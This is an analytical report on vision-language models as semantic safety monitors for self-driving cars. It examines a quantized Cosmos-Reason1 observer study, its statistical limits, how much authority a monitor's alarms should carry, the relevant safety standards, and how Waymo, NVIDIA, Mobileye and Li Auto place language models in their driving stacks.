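The study used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and trained further on robotics data. The model receives a fixed prompt and five video frames taken one second apart. It may output at most three tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for "Normal" or "Anomaly".

Without optimisation, the model takes about 25 seconds per frame on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The study reports cutting this to about half a second and credits NVFP4 quantization and FlashAttention2. NVFP4 stores most of the language model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. FlashAttention2 computes the same result as ordinary attention, but in small blocks that fit into fast on-chip memory. However, none of the results tables include NVFP4, and a version with 16-bit weights and FlashAttention2 took only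 0.485 seconds, so quantization explains little of the gain. The three-token limit probably helped a good deal, since a model produces its output one token at a time.

The video test used clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, in which learners must spot developing hazards. It compared 16-bit weights (BF16), 8-bit weights (INT8) and NF4, a different 4-bit format from NVFP4. The percentages of normal windows in the table are calculated from the published counts.

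| Format | Hazards flagged (of 66) | Normal windows flagged (of 180) | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 51 (77.3%) | 84 (46.7%) | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| INT8 | 50 (75.8%) | 81 (45.0%) | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| NF4 | 7 (10.6%) | 18 (10.0%) | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

The study rules out NF4 for video, where its recall fell to 10.6%. The model flagged about the same share of hazardous windows as normal ones, so an alarm was almost no help in telling them apart. NF4 still had the highest accuracy of the three, because most windows were normal and it rarely raised an alarm. A program that always answered "Normal" would have scored 73%. On still images, NF4 had done slightly better than INT8, so a developer who tested the compressed model only on photographs would have missed the problem.

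The other two formats are not ready for a car either. At two checks a second, BF16's false-positive rate would produce about 3,360 false alarms an hour. The study proposes acting only after several alarms in a row but did not test this. As with the earlier monitors, waiting for repeated alarms helps little when the cause of a false alarm stays in view.

### The baseline's near-perfect score

The study compares the VLM with FCDD, the statistical detector trained on clean and damaged roads. FCDD separated clean from damaged roads almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. But all the clean-road images came from Cityscapes and all the damaged-road images from RDD2022, which was recorded with different cameras in different places. A detector could reach that score by learning to tell the cameras apart, for instance by colour or viewing angle, without learning what a crack looks like. The study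 acknowledges this and reports that FCDD also flagged ordinary lane markings as anomalous. A fair test would need damaged and undamaged stretches of the same roads, filmed with the same camera.

The VLM's own still-image results come from the same mixture. In its best configuration, it flagged 806 of 1,715 damaged roads (47%) and 168 of 447 clean ones (38%). Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, was 82.8%, but flagging images at random would have given 79%, because 79% of the test images showed damage. If one image in 1,000 showed damage, about one alarm in 800 would be real.

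This matters because the study's safety targets are at least 80% precision and 90% recall, and it reports meeting the first. That precision figure, 82.8%, came from NF4 on photographs. On video, where the observer is supposed to work, the best precision was 38.2%. No configuration tested meets both targets. The road-damage images, which show potholes and cracks, are also a poor substitute for a truck carrying traffic lights, and the study acknowledges that they contain no misread signals. It advises against using the observer as the only safety layer, and the next planned step is a test on a vehicle at New York University. The evidence so far supports the claim that a VLM of this size can run fast enough, but whether it can detect semantic anomalies well enough is still open.

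### Do semantic hazards develop over seconds?

According to the study, a half-second delay is acceptable because semantic anomalies develop over seconds, not milliseconds. Two Waymo incidents from January 2026 support opposite conclusions.

The Austin school bus incident supports the premise. According to the NTSB, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in another lane, before the remote assistant sent the wrong answer and the Waymo drove on. This must have taken at least several seconds, during which the stop arms were out in broad daylight. An observer checking twice a second would have had many chances to raise an alarm before the Waymo moved.

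NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision that happened too quickly for a semantic observer to help. On 23 January, a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near a school in Santa Monica and hurried into the road between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. At that speed the Waymo covers 3.8 metres in the half second that the VLM needs for one verdict. Because the VLM's frames are a second apart, it might not have received an image of the girl in time. Only the car's ordinary collision avoidance, which is much faster, could have responded to her.

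But the circumstances that made a hazard likely had been visible for longer. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, five cars were queuing, and a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact. An observer could have recommended a lower speed before the girl entered the road. With a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph and 3.9 metres from 10 mph. The premise therefore holds better for such circumstances than for the hazard itself.

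A hazard can also last longer than the observer's memory. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, described a collision in which a Waymo followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. If an officer disappears behind a bus for six seconds, an observer that receives only the last five seconds of video has no record of the officer's signal.

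### A ladder of authority

A binary alarm can trigger a milder response than an immediate fail-safe takeover. In increasing order of power over the car, a designer can let the observer log the alarm, slow the car, ask a remote operator, veto a manoeuvre or stop the car.

An observer that only logs doesn't affect the journey. It marks recordings for engineers to review, so a false alarm wastes some storage and their time. This is the natural way to collect evidence before giving the observer more control, although engineers can't tell from a log how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked.

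Slowing down gives the system more time, softens any impact and is easy to reverse, but it may not be enough. In the San Antonio flood, the Waymo slowed and then entered the water. The recall report filed with NHTSA identifies this as the defect, saying the car "may slow but not stop". Slowing too sharply can also cause injuries. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people testing automated vehicles, and that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. An uncertain alarm should therefore slow the car gently.

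Remote operators add human judgement, but their capacity is limited. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the congestion. Waymo then paused the service. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator who handles each car separately may be unable to clear the jam.

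Suppose that 1,000 cars each send one question an hour to a team of 20 people, and each answer takes one person 30 seconds. The team can answer 2,400 questions an hour, so it has plenty of spare time. If a power cut makes every car send ten questions an hour, 10,000 arrive, and the backlog grows by 7,600 an hour. An observer that refers every doubtful scene to a person would add to the backlog on the days when the team is busiest.

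A veto forbids one manoeuvre and leaves the rest of the driving unchanged. It suits the failures in the 2025 school bus recall because, according to the account filed with NHTSA, the cars had stopped or were stopping and then set off again too soon. A veto could prevent the car from moving off while the observer reports an active stop arm. A false report would do little harm, because the car is already stationary and other drivers expect it to be.

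A stationary car can still do harm, so a veto on moving needs a way to end, and after a collision it probably needs a person to end it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) recounts two crashes that call for opposite rules. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), which a veto on moving would have prevented. In Arizona in November 2025, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but rolled onto his foot. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, and a veto on moving would have been a mistake because it would have kept the car on his foot.

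### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping on a fast road can be fatal, even though it looks like the safe choice when nothing else is certain. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The next day, FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported that nobody yet knew why the car had stopped.

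Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* later matched the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. The report lists the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a second match, to a crash in Mesa, Arizona, on 31 October 2025. A pickup hit a stationary Model 3 from behind on a freeway just after 3 a.m., killing the Model 3's driver.

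The causes are not public. According to Popa, Tesla redacted its account of each crash, the software the car was running and whether the system was approved for that road. Electrek considers phantom braking (braking for an obstacle that isn't there) the obvious suspect, but allows that a driver may have fallen ill while the system was driving. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that a driver may have fallen asleep. If the cause was phantom braking, a false detection stopped the car. If the driver was ill or asleep, the system may have been right that something was wrong, but its fallback left the driver in a live lane. The "Verified Engaged" label doesn't establish that the system caused the stop, only that it was active around the time of the crash.

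A better documented case involves a Waymo that stopped because it had reached the limits of where it could drive. According to Understanding AI, a routing error in October 2025 sent the car, which was not qualified for freeways, onto the US 101 freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles passed it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth swerved into a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

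That crash was one of 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed. Other drivers caused most of them. Apart from the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's possible mistakes all involved a car stopping where it shouldn't have or staying stopped too long. The review is good evidence that bad stops cause crashes, but it does little to show that missed hazards are rare, because a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone never appears in a list of crashes, and because the review relied on reports that Waymo wrote.

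Even when stopping is right, where the car stops can be a compromise. In March 2026, a Waymo in Texas stopped between the stop arm of a railway crossing and the track. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026), Waymo said that the lights had just begun to flash, and that braking hard enough to stop before the arm risked a collision from behind. The car was more than 2.5 metres from the track and the train passed safely. A bare command to stop doesn't account for these risks, so the planner has to choose where to stop and how hard to brake, allowing for the observer's delay.

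### Matching the response to the alarms

A non-semantic monitor and a semantic observer can produce four combinations of alarms. The table gives a proportionate response to each for a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. These responses are illustrative and have not been tested as a policy.

| Alarms | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | An ordinary street | Drive on, and log a random sample of scenes so that reviewers can look for missed hazards |
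| Non-semantic only | Low sun blinds the front camera | Slow until the car can stop within the distance its other sensors cover, and pull over if the alarm lasts |
| Semantic only | An officer beside a green light raises a palm | Ease off, veto entering the junction, and send a remote operator the image |
| Both | Brown water covers the road in heavy rain | Brake early, veto entering the water, and stop short of it in a place where following traffic has room |

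A non-semantic alarm should stand even if the semantic observer raises no alarm. In the low-sun example, the VLM may be using the same blinded camera, and a white image contains nothing to flag. The absence of a non-semantic alarm is equally weak evidence against a semantic one, since in the officer example the image is sharp and every detection is correct.

Two alarms usually justify a stronger response than one, but they are not always independent evidence. A reflection on a wet road could both disturb the depth estimate and lead the VLM to report floodwater. The right response also depends on the type of road. On a motorway, the car in the last row should use any remaining distance to reach the shoulder or an exit, because stopping in its lane would expose it to the same danger the two Teslas faced.

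### How much evidence each step needs

The balance of harms determines how reliable an alarm has to be. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real once the alarm has sounded, B the harm that the response then prevents, and C the harm it causes if the alarm is false. Acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > C / B.

The odds of a hazard after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the monitor's true-positive rate and divided by its false-positive rate.

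Some invented figures show how quickly the requirement rises. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real hazard, so the prior odds are about 0.001. If slowing gently prevents 40 units of harm and causes 0.1, then C/B is 0.0025, and the alarm has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.5. If stopping on a city street prevents 100 units and causes 5, the factor is 50. If stopping in a motorway lane prevents 100 and causes 50, the factor is 500.

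On the British video clips, the observer with 16-bit weights reached a factor of 1.7 (77.3% divided by 46.7%). On these assumptions, that is too low to justify letting it brake. The 2023 language model reached 4.2 alone, and 18 when the rule also required an alarm from SCOD, assuming the two make independent errors. Either factor would justify slowing gently, but not stopping.

Each step also needs its own evidence. For logging, the developer has to show only that the observer can't disturb the driving computer, for example by taking its memory or power. For slowing, the developer needs to know the number of false alarms per hour on the fleet's own roads and the risk of a rear-end collision. To let the observer question remote operators, a company needs to know how often they answer correctly and how long they take on the worst day of the year. A veto needs a test for each manoeuvre it can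 block, including how often it wrongly keeps the car waiting. A stop needs all of this, plus evidence that the places where the car stops are safe.

### What 46 hits in 50 can prove

The language model in the 2023 simulation caught 46 of 50 semantic anomalies, or 92%. With so few cases, luck could account for several points in either direction. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a rate p̂ measured on n independent cases:

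(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p̂ = 0.92 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.97, so the monitor could plausibly miss anywhere from one anomaly in 30 to nearly one in five. The observer's 51 hits in 66 give an interval from 0.66 to 0.86, which lies below the 90% target, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

A monitor with a measured rate of 92% would need about 865 anomalies to put the lower end of the interval above 90%. A monitor that catches every anomaly needs only 29, because a monitor with a true rate of 90% would catch n in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. By the same calculation, showing a rate of at least 99% takes 299 anomalies without a miss, and showing at least 99.9% takes 2,995.

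The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble what the car will meet. The 50 simulated anomalies were variations on three themes, so they contain less information than 50 unrelated ones, and the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. They also did not include flooded roads or fire hoses.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. To show at 95% confidence that an observer triggers fewer than one false stop in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day collects that in three days, with the observer only logging. If the fleet meets one semantic anomaly in every 100 hours, it also meets 865 of them in about nine days. But because misses raise no alarm, somebody has to find them in about 86,500 hours of mostly uneventful video, or estimate their number from a random sample. The count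 may have to start again whenever the developer changes the model, since recall fell from 77% to 11% when the weights were converted to NF4, which changed only their format.

### Failures with a shared cause

An observer is most useful if it keeps working when the driving system fails, but a fault in a shared camera, power supply or computer can disable both. Shared training data can also make both fail, and this is harder to see. If neither model's training data included a charged fire hose, both may treat one as debris, even if different companies trained them. Many VLMs are also built from the same few base models. Cosmos-Reason1 was built from Qwen2.5-VL, so as an observer it could share blind spots with a driving model built from Qwen2.5-VL.

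Safety engineers often describe such links with a beta factor, the share β of a component's failures that come from a shared cause and therefore strike both components. If the driving system and the observer each fail in a share m of hazards, both fail in about

βm + ((1 − β)m)².

With m = 10% and β = 0, that is 1%. With β = 20%, it is 2% + 0.64% = 2.64%. Better training might remove the 0.64% by eliminating every independent failure, but the 2% would remain. At that point, a second camera of a different type may help more than a better language model.

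Remote operators are not fully independent either, since they presumably see the street through the car's own cameras. Scene content can also mislead a VLM, so a sign or picture that confuses the driving system may confuse the observer too.

A single fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. If every car in a fleet runs the same observer and the observer can stop the car, one faulty update could also stop many cars at once. A company can reduce this risk by releasing each update to a few cars first and using a separate program to withdraw the observer's authority when its alarm rate jumps.

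### A complex driver and a simple checker

An older approach to untrustworthy software splits it into a complex driver and a simple checker. The driver plans the car's movements, and nobody tries to prove that it is always right. The checker examines each plan before the car carries it out. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker rejects it and switches to a fallback. Engineers have verified both the checker and the fallback, which are small enough to analyse completely, so the safety argument rests on these two parts.

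Under the stopping-distance rule, for example, the checker rejects any plan that would need more room to stop than the car has measured as clear. Engineers can prove that the code does this for every permitted input and finishes within a fixed time. They still have to justify the measured distance and the assumed braking, but they can state both assumptions precisely.

A large model is poorly suited to checking another learned model because it is itself too complex to check. No formula defines "this scene could mislead the car", so there is nothing to compare the model's output with, and nobody can analyse 7 billion parameters case by case. Elhafsi and colleagues found that the model's verdict can change with the order of the objects in a list. In the observer study, a very short prompt produced answers that the surrounding software couldn't read, so the model caught nothing.

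The model may be more useful as an adviser to the checker. It could lower the speed limit that the checker enforces or mark a stretch of road as closed, and the checker would apply these limits as strictly as any others. The model could make only a short list of requests, and ordinary code would bound each one. The code might cap braking at 2 m/s² for an unconfirmed alarm, refuse a request to stop on a railway crossing, and replace a veto with a question for a person after 30 seconds. These bounds are necessary because a request for caution can be dangerous, as the stationary Teslas suggest. With them, a model error can slow the journey but has only limited ways to make it dangerous.

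The checker limits the damage from the VLM's false alarms, but it does not catch hazards the VLM misses. If the VLM fails to report the officer's palm, the checker has no rule to apply and the car drives on. Evidence about missed hazards still has to come from tests.

### What the safety standards ask for

The observer study classifies its hazards under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics. Risk levels in the standard run from A to D, with D the strictest, and the study assigns D to a missed hazard and B to a needless fail-safe activation. But it also argues that needless activations are more disruptive than missed hazards, because the driving system handles what the observer misses. That contradicts both the classification and the reason for having an observer, which is to catch what the driving system can't. A recall target of 90% is also lenient for level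 D. For random hardware faults at that level, the ISO 26262 target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

The observer missed 15 of 66 hazards because it performed inadequately, without any malfunction. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this kind of failure. It aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of insufficiency. One is a gap in the specification, such as a missing rule for what a car should do about lights on a truck. The other is inadequate performance by a component, such as a VLM that doesn't notice a raised palm. The standard covers design, verification and validation, and also "activities during the operation phase", which gives monitoring a place in the safety argument. In October 2025, ISO listed it as due for revision.

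ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers topics the older standards barely address, such as whether the training data match the safety requirements and how a model's behaviour may change after release. A VLM observer is also a machine-learning component, so the guidance applies to both the observer and the model it monitors.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a particular sensor or architecture. None of these standards gives a detection rate at which a semantic observer may apply the brakes, so the company has to propose and defend one.

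Hodge and colleagues, in their October 2025 review of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for safety assurance, explain how to apply such an argument to a single component. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out how each component could contribute to them, and derive its requirements from that. They keep the verification data separate from the training data, and independent testers run the final checks. The developer also has to specify what happens after an alarm, including the immediate action, how to assess that action's effect, and how to correct the cause.

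For a veto at school buses, the requirement might be that the car never moves off while a stop arm is out. As evidence, the company could present 299 varied school-bus stops, recorded on the cameras the fleet uses, in which the observer caught every attempt to leave early. That would show a detection rate of at least 99% in those conditions. The company would also need figures for how long the veto kept cars waiting after the arm had folded, and a separate test in low sun, when the observer and the driving system are most likely to fail together.

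Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep logging breaches of its requirements after the cars go into service, because a breach can invalidate the safety case. A change elsewhere in the software can also invalidate it, such as the Waymo release of August 2025 that led to the school bus recall. A veto tested before that release would have had to handle a different pattern of mistakes after it.

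## What is publicly known of deployed vehicles

Outsiders cannot inspect the software in a robotaxi, so public knowledge of it comes mostly from company posts and talks, with some detail from answers to regulators. These sources describe designs more fully than results. The designs change within months, so each description below is dated where the date is known. The designs can be compared by the language model's role (driving, advising or monitoring), what checks the car's plan, what happens when that check disagrees with the plan, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the system.

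### Waymo

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a driving model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into a list of objects and a set of embeddings. The slow part is a vision-language model (VLM) that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. Both feed a third network, the world decoder, which forecasts how other road users will move and generates the car's trajectory.

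The full-size models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their output. It claims the students retain the larger models' superior performance but gives no figures. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the cars now on the road use this hybrid design. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the site that the fast part is for moments such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter".

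Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the VLM's contribution as "hints", for example about what a police officer's hand signals mean. Waymo found VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive by themselves. Waymo's conference slides from the same year show the VLM's embeddings entering the decoder, so at least part of a hint is a vector rather than an explicit instruction. Training presumably determines how much weight the decoder gives it. Neither source gives a rule for resolving conflicts between a hint and the fast part's output.

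A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that fail. Waymo calls this layer independent, but its December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the decoder's outputs. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same hazards as the driving model. The layer is also AI-based and uses what Waymo calls "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", so it may interpret scenes to some extent, though an outsider can't tell how much.

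Waymo also has a kind of semantic monitor, an AI model called the Critic, which does much of its work after the drive. It searches driving logs for poor decisions and flags them for engineers. Waymo argues that without the Critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds both from the same foundation model, so they may miss the same problems.

Waymo cites a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers as evidence of safety. That figure covers the whole service, including remote staff and the choice of where to drive, so it does not show how much the VLM or the validation layer contributes. Neither post cites an outside test of either component.

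### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which is on sale to the public, pairs two driving systems. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, an undated post from about early 2026, Kani writes that an end-to-end model drives while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. NVIDIA classes the CLA's system as "Level 2++", so a person still has to supervise it and also acts as its semantic monitor.

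NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" hands control to the simpler, rules-based stack when the learned system's confidence is low, according to TechInformed. The handover helps only if the learned system's confidence falls when it misreads a scene. It also gives the strangest scenes to the stack that is probably worse at interpreting them, although that stack may drive more cautiously.

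TechInformed identifies the learned stack as Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of models that reason through a driving scene in steps. But The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that Alpamayo is meant as a teacher model in the cloud, with smaller versions "eventually" running in the car, so it is unclear whether the first CLAs contain a model that reasons in language. NVIDIA's undated product page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but does not explain how they work.

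The CLA has had more outside scrutiny than the other systems described here, but Kani mentions no outside test of the switch between the two stacks. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test body, gave the car the best overall score of 2025 after tests that cover emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's software against United Nations requirements for complex electronics.

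### Mobileye

Mobileye supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers. Its January 2026 post, *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026*, presents a slow vision-language-semantic-action (VLSA) model, which Mobileye compares to an adult accompanying a young driver. VLSA gives the planner structured advice about the scene but does not output a trajectory or control the car. A fast system keeps control, subject to formal safety rules. Mobileye does not say in the post whether any car on the road uses VLSA yet.

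The rules belong to a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* lists its five subjects: safe distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes. The rules allow some risk, and designers have to decide how much is reasonable. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child could ride out at any moment and the safest car would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic.

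In a 2024 talk, Mobileye's executives also proposed a rule for disagreements. As Mobileye explains it, a Primary system plans a trajectory and a Guardian checks whether it is safe. If the Guardian rejects it, the car follows a trajectory from a third system, the Fallback. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, this gives the same result as a majority vote among three systems. Unlike a majority vote, it also works for decisions with many possible answers, such as the exact path through a bend, where three systems could produce three different answers.

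The car goes wrong if the Guardian accepts a bad plan, or if it rejects any plan and the Fallback's is bad too. If each of the three errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of wrong decisions is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03%.

That is over thirty times better than one system alone. But the benefit depends on the systems failing independently, and three systems that all treat an empty lane as safe to use will make the same mistake when an officer has closed it.

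In its post, Mobileye assigns the slow system decisions that need reasoning about the whole scene but "don't affect safety". This division of labour has a weak point, because responding to a police officer's raised palm needs that kind of reasoning and also affects safety.

### Li Auto

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto put a VLM into customers' cars early. Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024) dates the full rollout to 23 October 2024. The car had a fast end-to-end model for ordinary driving and a slower VLM for complex scenes. According to the company, as reported in KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech*, the end-to-end model was sufficient for about 95% of routine driving, and the VLM was for the other 5%.

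Li Auto soon replaced the pairing with a vision-language-action (VLA) model that integrates the two, which it presented in March 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (2025). A VLA model takes in images and language and produces the driving action. KrASIA's *Li Auto’s E2E architect departs as company shifts focus to VLA* reports that managers thought adding a VLM had not closed the gap in higher-order decisions. Li Xiang, the chief executive, called end-to-end driving "more of an imitation process" that struggled in unfamiliar situations. The VLA model launched with the Li i8 in July 2025. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* reports that its training relied more on simulation and less on copying human drivers.

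Li Auto thus went from using a language model to advise the driving system to having one drive the car in about nine months. The change reflects a judgement about driving quality and doesn't show that the new system is safer. Huang (2026), who introduces a later model, MindVLA-U1, acknowledges that VLA models have often planned worse than models without language, and attributes this to how developers have combined the models' parts.

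The table compares the designs. "Unclear" means that the accounts above do not settle the point.

| System and date | Role of the language model | What checks the plan | When they disagree | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 to August 2026 | Advises | Onboard validation layer | The layer blocks the plan; no rule given for an ignored hint | None cited for the VLM or the layer |
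| NVIDIA in the CLA, early 2026 | Unclear; an end-to-end model drives | Rules-based stack and a human driver | Low confidence triggers a switch to the rules-based stack | Several, but none cited for the switch |
| Mobileye, January 2026 | Advises | Formal safety rules | The formal rules take precedence | None cited |
| Li Auto, October 2024 | Handles complex scenes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
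| Li Auto, July 2025 | Drives | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Semantic understanding inside the driver or outside it

None of these companies describes an independent VLM that monitors the driving system and can stop it. Waymo and Mobileye build semantic understanding into planning and rely mainly on physical and legal checks outside it. Researchers such as Elhafsi and colleagues favor a separate monitor that assesses the meaning of the scene.

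The companies have a good argument for putting the VLM inside the driver. There it can influence every decision by degrees, such as by giving a slightly wider berth or changing lanes earlier, while a separate monitor can only interrupt. The driver can also combine the VLM's output with precise distances from lidar, which a VLM working from camera images lacks. Engineers can test a rule about stopping distance far more thoroughly than a model's assessment of a scene. And false alarms from a separate monitor create needless stops, which have caused crashes.

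Waymo makes a related argument that some outside check is needed. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as relying on end-to-end networks, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo.

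The case for an independent monitor is that those outside checks can pass a plan based on a misread scene. The driver's own VLM can't be relied on to catch the error, because the VLM may have caused it or the decoder may have ignored the VLM's hint. The objection that an independent monitor would be too slow is weaker than it used to be. To build LSRE, the classifier whose alarm filter was discussed earlier, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a VLM to label a sparse sample of scenes for risks such as an officer's gesture. They then train a small classifier on those labels, using the internal values of a model that predicts how the scene will develop. The classifier runs in real time, so the VLM doesn't have to.

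In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the road beside it is physically clear. Waymo says the VLM recognises the danger and prompts the car to turn round or take another route. When that works, semantic understanding inside the driving system is the better design, because the car changes its route smoothly and nobody has to intervene.

Suppose that the VLM mistakes the smoke for fog, or that the decoder gives its warning too little weight, and the car plans to pass in the clear lane. The path is clear of obstacles, stays within the speed limit and leaves room to stop, so a check limited to physics and traffic law approves it. An independent semantic monitor could still catch the hazard, provided that it doesn't also misread the smoke.

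That second chance also brings false alarms, because city cars pass steaming manholes, food stalls and lorries with dirty exhausts. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 such harmless scenes for each real fire, the driver misreads 10% of fires, and the monitor catches 90% of those mistakes but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless scenes. For each real fire, the monitor then raises 100 false alarms and corrects 0.09 mistakes, or about 1,100 false alarms per correction. If the driver misreads only 1% of fires, the figure rises to about 11,000. So as the driver improves, the monitor's false-alarm rate has to fall for the monitor to be worth having.

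These figures are invented, but they suggest that to settle the dispute, companies would need to publish how often the driver ignores a correct hint and how often the outside check stops the resulting plan. Until they do, the burning vehicle is a reason to want a semantic monitor, though perhaps only one that can slow the car or ask a question, and companies already have someone to answer it.

### Remote assistance

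Remote assistants are the semantic check already in use. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. The car sends a request, a person answers, and the driving system can use or reject the answer. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

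This arrangement is a two-stage cascade in which the driving system sends a question when its confidence is low and a person answers it. Like other cascades, it misses errors that the first stage doesn't flag, so the person gets no question when the car misreads a scene with high confidence.

The ability to reject bad advice also gives limited protection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies, all of which gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report contrasts these assurances with the case of a Waymo in Austin that passed a school bus after receiving a wrong answer. A car requests advice when its software cannot resolve a situation, so it often has little basis for overruling the reply. It can refuse to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall, but it may be unable to check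 an answer about what a scene means, having just failed to interpret the scene itself.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how close a remote team is to its limit.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote team reached that limit on 20 December 2025, during the San Francisco power cut described earlier, when too many cars sent confirmation requests before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo said three days later that it had set up these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

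Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

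Over those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a vehicle that can't proceed without help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

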